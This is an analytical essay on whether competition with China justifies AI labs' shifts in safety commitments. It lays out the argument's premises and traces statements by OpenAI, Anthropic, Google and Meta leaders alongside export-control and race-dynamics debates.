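# Competition with China as a justification for AI labs' changes of course

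## The argument from competition with China, step by step

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its requests for the Trump administration's upcoming AI Action Plan, including relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work and government backing for data centers. OpenAI (2025) tied every request to competition with China, whose ruling Communist Party it described as "determined to overtake us by 2030".

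The China argument is that a company must take some step because otherwise China would gain or keep an advantage in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to a 2017 plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and to Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the US Senate that limits on work such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. AI companies now use the argument to defend faster development, military contracts, data centers in the Gulf and opposition to regulation. Some of these steps are changes of course from what the company had earlier promised or practiced.

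Speakers usually give the argument in a sentence. Written out, it needs six premises:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to catch up with American ones or overtake them.
2. China's government wants such a lead and would use it harmfully.
3. A lead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage.
4. This company's decision affects the gap between the two countries.
5. The company needs this particular step to have that effect, and cheaper means would not do.
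6. The gain outweighs the risk that the step adds.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the world, and someone with no stake in any AI company could accept them. Premises 4 and 5 are about one particular company and one particular step. The conclusion follows only if all six premises are at least roughly true, but a defender need not be certain of any of them. If losing to China would be terrible enough, even a modest chance of it may justify a precaution with serious downsides. That weighing belongs in premise 6.

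### Terms

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the Chinese companies trying to match them.

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialized chips, that a lab uses to train and run its models. Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, calls it the most important ingredient of a frontier model. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, each equal step up in ability requires multiplying those resources by the same factor, and the gap between two competitors depends on the ratio of their compute.

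US and allied export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022. Smugglers evade them by moving American chips into China through third countries.

Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, including a thief who copies the file. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does and as Meta did with its Llama models. These are called open-weight models.

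Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. It requires a large number of the stronger model's answers to questions, but not its weights. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) cite Anthropic's finding that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

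### What each premise claims

"Catch up or overtake" in premise 1 covers two different situations. The usual measure is the capability gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be thirteen or fourteen if the Chinese labs could not follow American work so closely. It compares them to a cyclist in the leader's slipstream, and counts distillation as only one of the ways they follow. A lab that halves its distance by following will find it easier to stay near the leader than to pass, because once it draws level it has less left to copy. A short gap is therefore better evidence for catching up than for overtaking.

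Premise 2 combines a claim about what China's government wants with a claim about what it would do, and one could be true without the other. The philosophers Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and they fear that an American sprint could provoke it to start. Someone who agrees with them might still fear what the Communist Party would do with a decisive lead. A government's aims can also change. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points to the party's record of redirecting capital quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity, and treats its present views on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) as liable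 to change.

Premise 3 has a strong form and a weak form. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify the strong form with a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Such a lead is usually expected to come from automation, with AGI doing most of the labor, research speeding up, and economic and technical superiority turning into military superiority. In the weak form, the premise is only that being ahead is valuable. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI system in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. One can find that prospect unwelcome without believing that a lead in AI could bring world domination.

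Arbel and Tokson reject the strong form of the premise. They see no finish line in AI, and they think knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI released o1, the first of its kind. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how that can't be learned from a paper. So the premise may be truer of chips than of models. The kind of advantage a speaker has in mind also matters for policy. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military from economic victory. A government that expects a war fought with AI will guard its best systems even from third countries, while one that wants economic supremacy has reason to sell them.

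A government could make the argument up to this point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, which is about governments, needs only four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever alone controls it gains a decisive advantage, national security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing to build it or will. A company's argument also needs premise 4. The gap is between the two countries' best models, so a lab that slows down changes it only if that lab is at or near the front and no other American lab takes its place. Even then the effect may be smaller than it looks, because Chinese labs that learn from American models would have fewer new ones to learn from.

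Premise 5 is the one speakers most often leave out. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If Chhabra (2025) is right, any other step should be compared with export controls, and a company that asks for something else has to explain what it would add. Light regulation, a frequent request, is not obviously necessary. Sheehan (2026) observes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI.

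For premise 6, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racer's case as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing scores higher whatever the other country does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to this scoring. They think racing adds dangers for the winner too, such as a preventive war or AI systems that escape human control, and makes the other side more likely to race. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible.

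### Accepting the race and rejecting the step

Someone can accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject the company's proposal. The blogger Scott Alexander does so in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepts that there is a race and wants the free world to reach superintelligence first, but he rejects opposition to safety laws such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and protects whistleblowers.

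Alexander estimates that such laws add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1%. The United States had about ten times China's compute, and the laws would cut that ratio to about 9.8. Letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell its better chips to China would cut it to about two, according to figures he takes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Under OpenAI's logarithmic rule, the safety laws would reduce the lead by about 1% and the chip sales by about 70%.

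Strange Loop Canon, replying to Alexander, disputes his 1% estimate. Facebook's legal department is about 2,000 people out of 80,000, or 2.5% of the staff, but it argues that the strain on the business is far greater than that share because compliance slows everyone else. This is a fair objection to the size of the estimate, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the laws to matter as much as the chips, so Alexander's ranking of the two seems more reliable than his numbers.

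The same fear can also support nearly the opposite step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, does not want China to win a race to superintelligence either. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an international deal. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race, he proposes that American labs resume as slowly as they can without losing.

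### Sound, sincere, or the real reason

Critics and defenders of the China argument often don't distinguish between whether it is sound, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it explains what the company did.

An episode from 2017 shows that answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. According to the New Yorker, as repeated by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officers that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, so his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official came to think that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". If the official was right, that is evidence against Altman's sincerity, but it doesn't show whether China had such a program, which depends on evidence from China, or whether the United States would have been wise to spend the money, which depends on all six premises.

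Executives may sincerely believe the argument about China even if it did not cause their decision. A lab that needs data centers to serve its customers would want them even if every Chinese developer were ten years behind. To judge whether the argument caused a decision, it helps to ask what the company would have done without a Chinese competitor. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to come indirectly from the timing of the decision, the money at stake, and how the company behaves when the same reasoning goes against its interests.

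The third question is hard to answer for Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the company now promises to delay dangerous models only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This condition is clearly about competition, but Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, and a lead over them would matter to it commercially even if no Chinese lab existed.

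Alexander's charge that many opponents of safety laws also favor selling chips to China belongs with these last two questions. He names David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. The charge gives some reason to doubt that these people are motivated by fear of China, but an argument applied selectively may still be sound.

### Four views of the argument

Anthropic and others who think democracies must hold the lead want democratic countries to shape the rules for AI, and they favor strict export controls to keep China behind. Sacks and Nvidia have defended the spread view, which holds that the United States wins by having the world run on American chips, clouds and models. Critics such as the AI Now Institute argue that the race story benefits the companies that tell it by bringing them government patronage. Advocates of pacing would deliberately slow gains in capability so that safety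 work can keep up, even though this would use up part of the American lead.

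## From pledges against racing to calls to win

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was telling American officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017, the year before OpenAI published the Charter in which it worried about racing. This timing contradicts the account that OpenAI and Anthropic began by warning against a race and started to talk about winning only once China caught up.

### Google, then China

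The first rival Altman named was Google. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protests OpenAI's plan to loosen its nonprofit control, reproduces an email from the time of the company's founding. In it Altman judged that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The later argument about China uses the same reasoning.

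By the summer of 2017 the competitor was China. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described Altman's meetings with intelligence officials in a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, and thezvi quotes the passage in the newsletter *OpenAI #16*. When officials pressed Altman for evidence of the Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in several meetings, and after one of them he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but never did. US intelligence looked into the matter and found no sign of such a project, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). The official who called the claim a sales pitch had helped investigate it.

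Altman told the magazine that he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts "in exactly this way", which disputes the wording but leaves open whether he made a similar claim. thezvi thinks the claim was false however he worded it. All these reports go back to one magazine article, so they don't corroborate each other. Altman could have cited the Chinese plan of July 2017 for a weaker but more accurate claim, that China's government wanted to lead in AI.

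Also in 2017, Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, suggested an international body for cooperation on safety, to avoid an arms race. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, drawing on the same investigation, reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, preferred to play powers such as China and Russia against each other, for instance by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the aim as a "prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", since each government would fear that another would pay. If OpenAI's leaders had believed that Beijing was running a crash program to build AGI, they would have had good reason not to consider selling it their technology.

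Brockman says he was not serious about the idea, and OpenAI disputes that anyone was, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Several people involved told the New Yorker that executives grew more excited about it over time, and documents from the period support their account. The executives dropped the idea after employees talked about quitting.

### The Charter's promise

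OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 and still posts it. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

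This is narrower than a pledge not to race. OpenAI promised to yield to only one kind of rival, and it named no one outside the company to judge which rivals qualified. The Charter does not mention China or any other country. A company that regards every Chinese lab as answerable to the Communist Party could race those labs without ever yielding and still keep the promise. OpenAI also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, which gave it a standing reason to keep up with whoever was ahead. But OpenAI's reason for the promise also applies to a race against China. If racing leaves too little time for safety, it does so whether the competitor is Google or DeepSeek.

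The promise came under strain within about a year, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment. Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Preserving this clause came first, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and finally made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his memory of the scene. If he is right about the contract, OpenAI weakened its promise to satisfy an investor, not to compete with China.

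OpenAI still cited the clause in February 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome and described it as assisting others "instead of racing with them". Farrow and Marantz suggest that the time to act on it arguably came in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". Their reading stretches the clause, which depends on a particular rival being close to AGI, while Altman was writing about the technology as a whole.

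OpenAI has since published a set of principles without the promise. In *Our principles*, dated 26 April, Altman (2026) instead expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the 2018 text because it is an expectation with no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop in anyone's favor. It is also broader, because partners no longer have to be value-aligned and the wording therefore does not rule out a Chinese lab. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a change of focus, from safety and long-term risk in 2018 to AI as a tool that is already changing society. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its public policy.

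In the same text, Altman commits to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He does not explain why the promise to stop competing is missing, or mention China. Since the Charter is still on the website, it is unclear whether the promise still binds OpenAI. If the company has abandoned it, it did so without using the China argument, which could have justified the change.

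### Anthropic and the delayed Claude

In March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic, the company that Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded, published *Core views on AI safety*. It began by comparing AI's possible impact to that of the industrial revolution and admitting that its founders "aren't confident it will go well". Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy systems they cannot trust.

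The statement limited what Anthropic would publish and show. It did not bind the company to stay behind its competitors, and Anthropic was already training advanced models because it held that safety researchers need them. The best evidence that Anthropic gave something up out of reluctance to race is its delay in releasing the first version of Claude, its AI model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Amodei said that the company had held Claude back for roughly six months just before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety, he said, and also unsure that it wanted "to be the ones to kind of kick off a race". He thinks the delay had commercial consequences. He had been invited to show that Anthropic's mission was more than marketing, so the example is flattering, but a delay before ChatGPT is consistent with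 what the company wrote in 2023.

The race Amodei had hesitated to start was among American companies. Until shortly before the interview, he said, only three to five companies could produce frontier models, and all were in the United States. He was unimpressed by the low cost of DeepSeek's model, which he thought fit the existing trend, in which the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. But he said DeepSeek was the first Chinese company able to go "toe to toe" with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in engineering, "and that actually worries me".

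Amodei did change his mind about how close China's developers were. But he had already argued in an October 2024 essay, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, that democracies should hold the lead. Someone can consistently hold back a model to avoid starting a race and then want to win once others have started it. However, Anthropic's 2023 warning about races between nations applies to that race too, and a faster Chinese competitor makes the warning more pressing.

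### Altman in Beijing and in Washington

On 10 June 2023 Altman spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which China's science ministry and Beijing's city government support (Inquirer Technology, *OpenAI CEO Asks China For AI Rule Making*). "The stakes for global cooperation have never been higher," he said (Zheng, Bloomberg, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*). He praised China's AI talent as some of the best in the world and said that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, would need the best minds from every country. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (2023) presented the speech as a call for global rules in which China could play a significant role.

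Thirteen months later Altman published *Who will control the future of AI?* in The Washington Post. He described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies lead in AI and spread its benefits, and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to entrench their power. He cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. He asked for better protection of American labs against theft and a large build-out of data centers and power. He also wanted the United States to keep talking with China about rules for AI.

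The two texts are less opposed than their titles and settings suggest. In 2024 Altman still wanted both Chinese help with alignment and an American lead, but their order of importance had changed. In Beijing he spoke to researchers about a shared technical problem, while in The Washington Post he addressed people who could grant permits and money. The fact about China that he cited in 2024 was seven years old, so it cannot explain the shift. Kanchwala reports that Altman had long adjusted his comparison of AGI to the Manhattan Project to suit his audience, stressing urgency and national competition to government officials, and danger and the need for international coordination to safety-minded listeners.

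Altman had reason to expect that emphasizing rivalry with China would work in Washington. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that officials who start out favoring regulation change their tone when he brings up China, and end up saying "we need to beat the Chinese". Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word China to anything in Washington gets it done. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times.

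None of this proves that Altman was insincere. According to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, a former board member told Farrow that Altman "believes the shifting realities of his sales pitches as he's saying them". If that is a fair description, asking whether he believed the China argument at a given moment reveals little, because he would have believed whatever he was telling each audience. The closest thing to a fresh estimate of China in his record is a mild one from February 2026, when he told CNBC that the progress of Chinese technology companies was "remarkable". He said they were "near the frontier" in some areas but still trailed in others, as eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026) reports.

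### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, urged caution in an interview with Time magazine in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and said AI developers should not move fast and break things. In February 2025 he and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote on Google's blog that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The post announced a revision of Google's principles, including its policy on weapons. Within a week of the post, Hassabis said DeepSeek's new model was probably the best work he had seen from China but contained no new scientific advance. There is little sign that a new belief about China led to his change of emphasis.

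Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had made no pledge against racing. In 2018, while testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he told senators that limits on American companies would help Chinese ones and spoke of "a real strategic and competitive threat". Transformer contrasts this with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, which it regards as a stunt to court the Chinese government. If Zuckerberg turned against China, he did so between 2016 and 2018, when Facebook was facing regulation at home and the Senate was not yet discussing AGI.

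In 2024, Zuckerberg and Altman both cited competition with China as a reason to keep releasing models the way their companies already did. Two days before Altman's article appeared, Zuckerberg published an open letter in favor of open-weight models. He wrote that America's advantage is open and decentralized innovation, and that closing models would not keep them from China because weights are easy to steal. Altman was just as worried about theft, but he concluded that labs should guard their weights better.

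### What had changed in the world

The table sets the statements beside the events that might have prompted them.

| Date | Event | What lab leaders said |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | Altman wants someone other than Google to build AI first |
| Summer 2017 | China publishes its plan to lead in AI by 2030 | Altman tells US officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| April 2018 | | OpenAI publishes its Charter; Zuckerberg warns the Senate about Chinese competitors |
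| October–November 2022 | Washington restricts chip sales to China; OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | | Anthropic explains why it does not publish capabilities research |
| June 2023 | | Altman, speaking to a Beijing conference, calls for cooperation |
| July 2024 | | Altman contrasts democratic with authoritarian AI; Zuckerberg defends open weights |
| October 2024 | | Amodei argues for a lead by democracies |
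| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Donald Trump takes office | |
| February–March 2025 | | Hassabis writes that democracies should lead; Amodei says DeepSeek worries him; OpenAI ties its requests to China |
| April 2026 | | Altman publishes principles without the promise to stop competing |
| September 2026 | | Amodei calls for pacing; Altman praises the idea of a US–China deal |

Observers disagree about when the race story began because they are describing different claims. Transformer traces it to China's 2017 plan, which made Americans afraid of losing leadership in AI generally. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) starts with the release of ChatGPT and calls the story misleading. The claim that both countries are racing to AGI became common only after that release. Altman's pitch to the intelligence officials is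 an early exception, since it already presented AGI as the goal of the race.

China's AI plan does not explain why the labs changed course, since OpenAI wrote its Charter about nine months after the plan was published and did not mention China. ChatGPT's release is a better explanation, but its effect came through the United States. It started a commercial contest among American companies and, according to Transformer, made senior Biden administration officials much more worried about AGI. Washington was already thinking about China by then. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act, and the government imposed broad chip controls a month before ChatGPT's release. Altman's 2024 description of the stakes therefore used terms already familiar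 in Washington. Lab leaders had not simply borrowed those terms from officials, though, because many of the commission's members came from the industry.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the strongest reason to reconsider how far behind Chinese developers were. It came six months after Altman's article and three months after Amodei's essay, so it could not have caused either. Whether it caused the harder tone of 2025 is difficult to tell, because DeepSeek released it on the day Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. David Sacks said that R1 showed "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". A lab leader who spoke more urgently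 about China that spring may have been responding to R1 or to the change of president.

According to Fortune, in September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and Altman said that Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI development.

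## The case that democracies must hold the lead

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poverty. Amodei was less hopeful about peace and democracy. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor free countries, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats, and he concluded that democracies must have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

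Amodei's "current guess" at how to do this is the entente strategy, named after a paper that the think tank RAND was about to publish. A coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It uses its AI advantage to gain military superiority, and offers the benefits of AI to every country that supports its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. At best, Amodei thinks, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed. He acknowledges that the coalition's advantage in AI may be temporary, so the strategy depends on premise 3, that a lead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage.

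### From copies to national power

Training a model takes a huge number of chips, and the lab can then use them to run many copies of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in about 2027 and taking ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. A government that controlled such a workforce could have it design drones, speed up their manufacture, coordinate millions of them in battle, break into computer systems, or plan strategy and diplomacy. Amodei compares a war against a country without equivalent AI to one between humans and mice.

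Economic power would come from faster research in fields such as semiconductors and biotechnology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) illustrates cyber power with an existing model, the company's own Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure.

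Amodei fears autocracies in particular because AI would remove a check on their repression. They now depend on people to carry it out, and people have limits to how inhumane they will be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger claim in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that, in his view, explains the lopsided result of the 1991 Gulf War. He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the Gulf War, an American-led coalition defeated an Iraqi army of similar size in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

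### How a short lead might grow

A six-month lead can matter more as progress speeds up. Suppose that models improve by one unit of ability a month and China's best are six months behind, so the leader is six units ahead. Then AI takes over much of the research, and the pace rises to ten units a month, first in the leading country and six months later in China. Chinese labs still reach each level six months late, but the leader's advantage grows to 60 units. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it.

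That kind of advantage disappears six months after progress levels off. It lasts only if the leader uses the time to do something the follower can't undo, or if the lead grows. Anthropic expects it to grow. Labs need compute to run the experiments that lead to better training methods, and those methods get more out of every chip. As AI does more of the research, the lab with more chips also has more researchers. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector.

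A lead compounds only through discoveries that the leader can keep to itself. Aschenbrenner lends some support to Arbel and Tokson's objection that knowledge in AI leaks too fast for a lead to last. He thinks someone could convey the main ideas behind a model in a one-hour call, which is why he wants much more secrecy.

Amodei has become more confident, without claiming to be sure, about the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. In 2024 he expected this loop but thought it would matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit progress in other sciences. In January 2025 he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it was "unclear" whether a world in which only the United States and its allies had powerful AI would last. He claimed only that a temporary lead might become durable. A year later he reported that AI was writing much of Anthropic's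 code, guessed that one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one or two years, and warned of a "runaway advantage" for whoever was ahead. His evidence is about how fast one lab works, so it gives little indication of whether a close follower would fall further behind.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its two scenarios in May 2026, when it said American models were "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the lead is growing. Chinese labs can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the second, smuggled chips, overseas data centers, distillation and looser controls have kept Chinese models only a few months behind. Beijing has adopted them faster in its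 economy and military, and Chinese companies are selling cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, more money to enforce the rules against smuggling, and an end to Chinese labs' use of restricted chips in foreign data centers. The House of Representatives passed a bill to end that last practice by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when the paper appeared. Anthropic also wants a law stating that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and government support for exports of American AI.

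The paper gives no calculation behind the figure of 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk's estimate of thirteen or fourteen months, for Chinese labs unable to follow American work closely, is at the low end of that range, and stopping distillation alone might gain less. Anthropic also treats the outcome as depending almost entirely on choices made in Washington, and does not describe a future in which the United States adopts every measure and China still catches up.

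Amodei thinks China will probably catch up in chips, but too late to matter. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that catching up would take 10 to 15 years, while the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The case for chip controls as a way to win therefore depends heavily on his forecast of when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, China will have caught up by then, according to his own estimate.

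### What counts as a lead

Anthropic warns that the word "race", which its paper also uses, can give the false impression of a finish line. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: model ability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers model ability the most important but "not sufficient". In its second scenario, the United States still has better models but no security advantage over China.

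Like Anthropic, Arbel and Tokson see no finish line, but they conclude that being ahead is worth less than racers think, while Anthropic concludes that democracies must keep winning. Aschenbrenner believes in something close to a finish line, after which the leader dominates everyone else. Whether there is a finish line affects premise 6. A continuing contest can justify export controls and a good deal of spending, but accepting grave risks to stay ahead can be justified only if there is a real chance that Aschenbrenner is right.

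### Factories, energy and time

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both concede that China is stronger in industry. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and capital to military uses and, with its industrial base, might take a commanding lead. Aschenbrenner notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Both argue that a large enough lead in AI would outweigh these strengths. Aschenbrenner expects AI to run robots that build more robot factories, until the leading country also outproduces its rival.

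The Gulf War is weak support for this. The coalition had spent decades designing, building and training with the weapons it used, and it was far richer than Iraq. A new model would give the United States better weapon designs, but the country would still have to build the weapons, and China manufactures more. If building the factories takes three years and the lead is 18 months, China would have comparable AI before most of the new weapons existed. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown "frictions" could slow things down, but thinks pre-superintelligence militaries would still be hopelessly outclassed within years.

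The argument is much stronger for software. Anthropic expects governments to field advances in targeting, vulnerability discovery and drone coordination within "weeks, not years", because these can run on existing equipment. A one-year lead is easier to turn into power in cyber operations than in ships or missiles.

### Why a rival might strike or steal first

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them. Better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile. Amodei is less certain that nuclear deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. If China's leaders believe either of them, they have a reason to act while their deterrent still works. Aschenbrenner accepts this, writing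 in a note that there will be "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy extends its lead.

Amodei's solution is a lead of perhaps two years. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses. But the offer would come just as China's government became sure it would lose, when it would have the least to gain from waiting. The promise would also be hard to believe. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the goal was only to keep China from military dominance, but the entente he proposes is meant to promote democracy. In 2026 he wrote that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

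Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could replace the lead. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who built a few more would have gained little. A cheater on an AI treaty could gain far more if a lead of a few months is decisive. This objection depends on the strong form of premise 3, and is much weaker if a short lead brings only a modest advantage.

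A monopoly may also be more dangerous than a balance. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* points out that the United States dropped atomic bombs only while no other country had them. Amodei replies that a balance between AI powers could divide the world into spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each autocracy repressing its own people indefinitely. But an American lead would not prevent repression inside China either, unless the United States used that lead to interfere there.

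A rival could steal AI technology more easily than it could go to war over it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that American labs' security was so poor that China could easily take their methods or model weights. With the weights of a model that can do AI research, Chinese labs could start their own feedback loop without training a model themselves. On this reasoning, a lab that speeds up without protecting its weights may be helping China.

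### What the view allows a company and asks of governments

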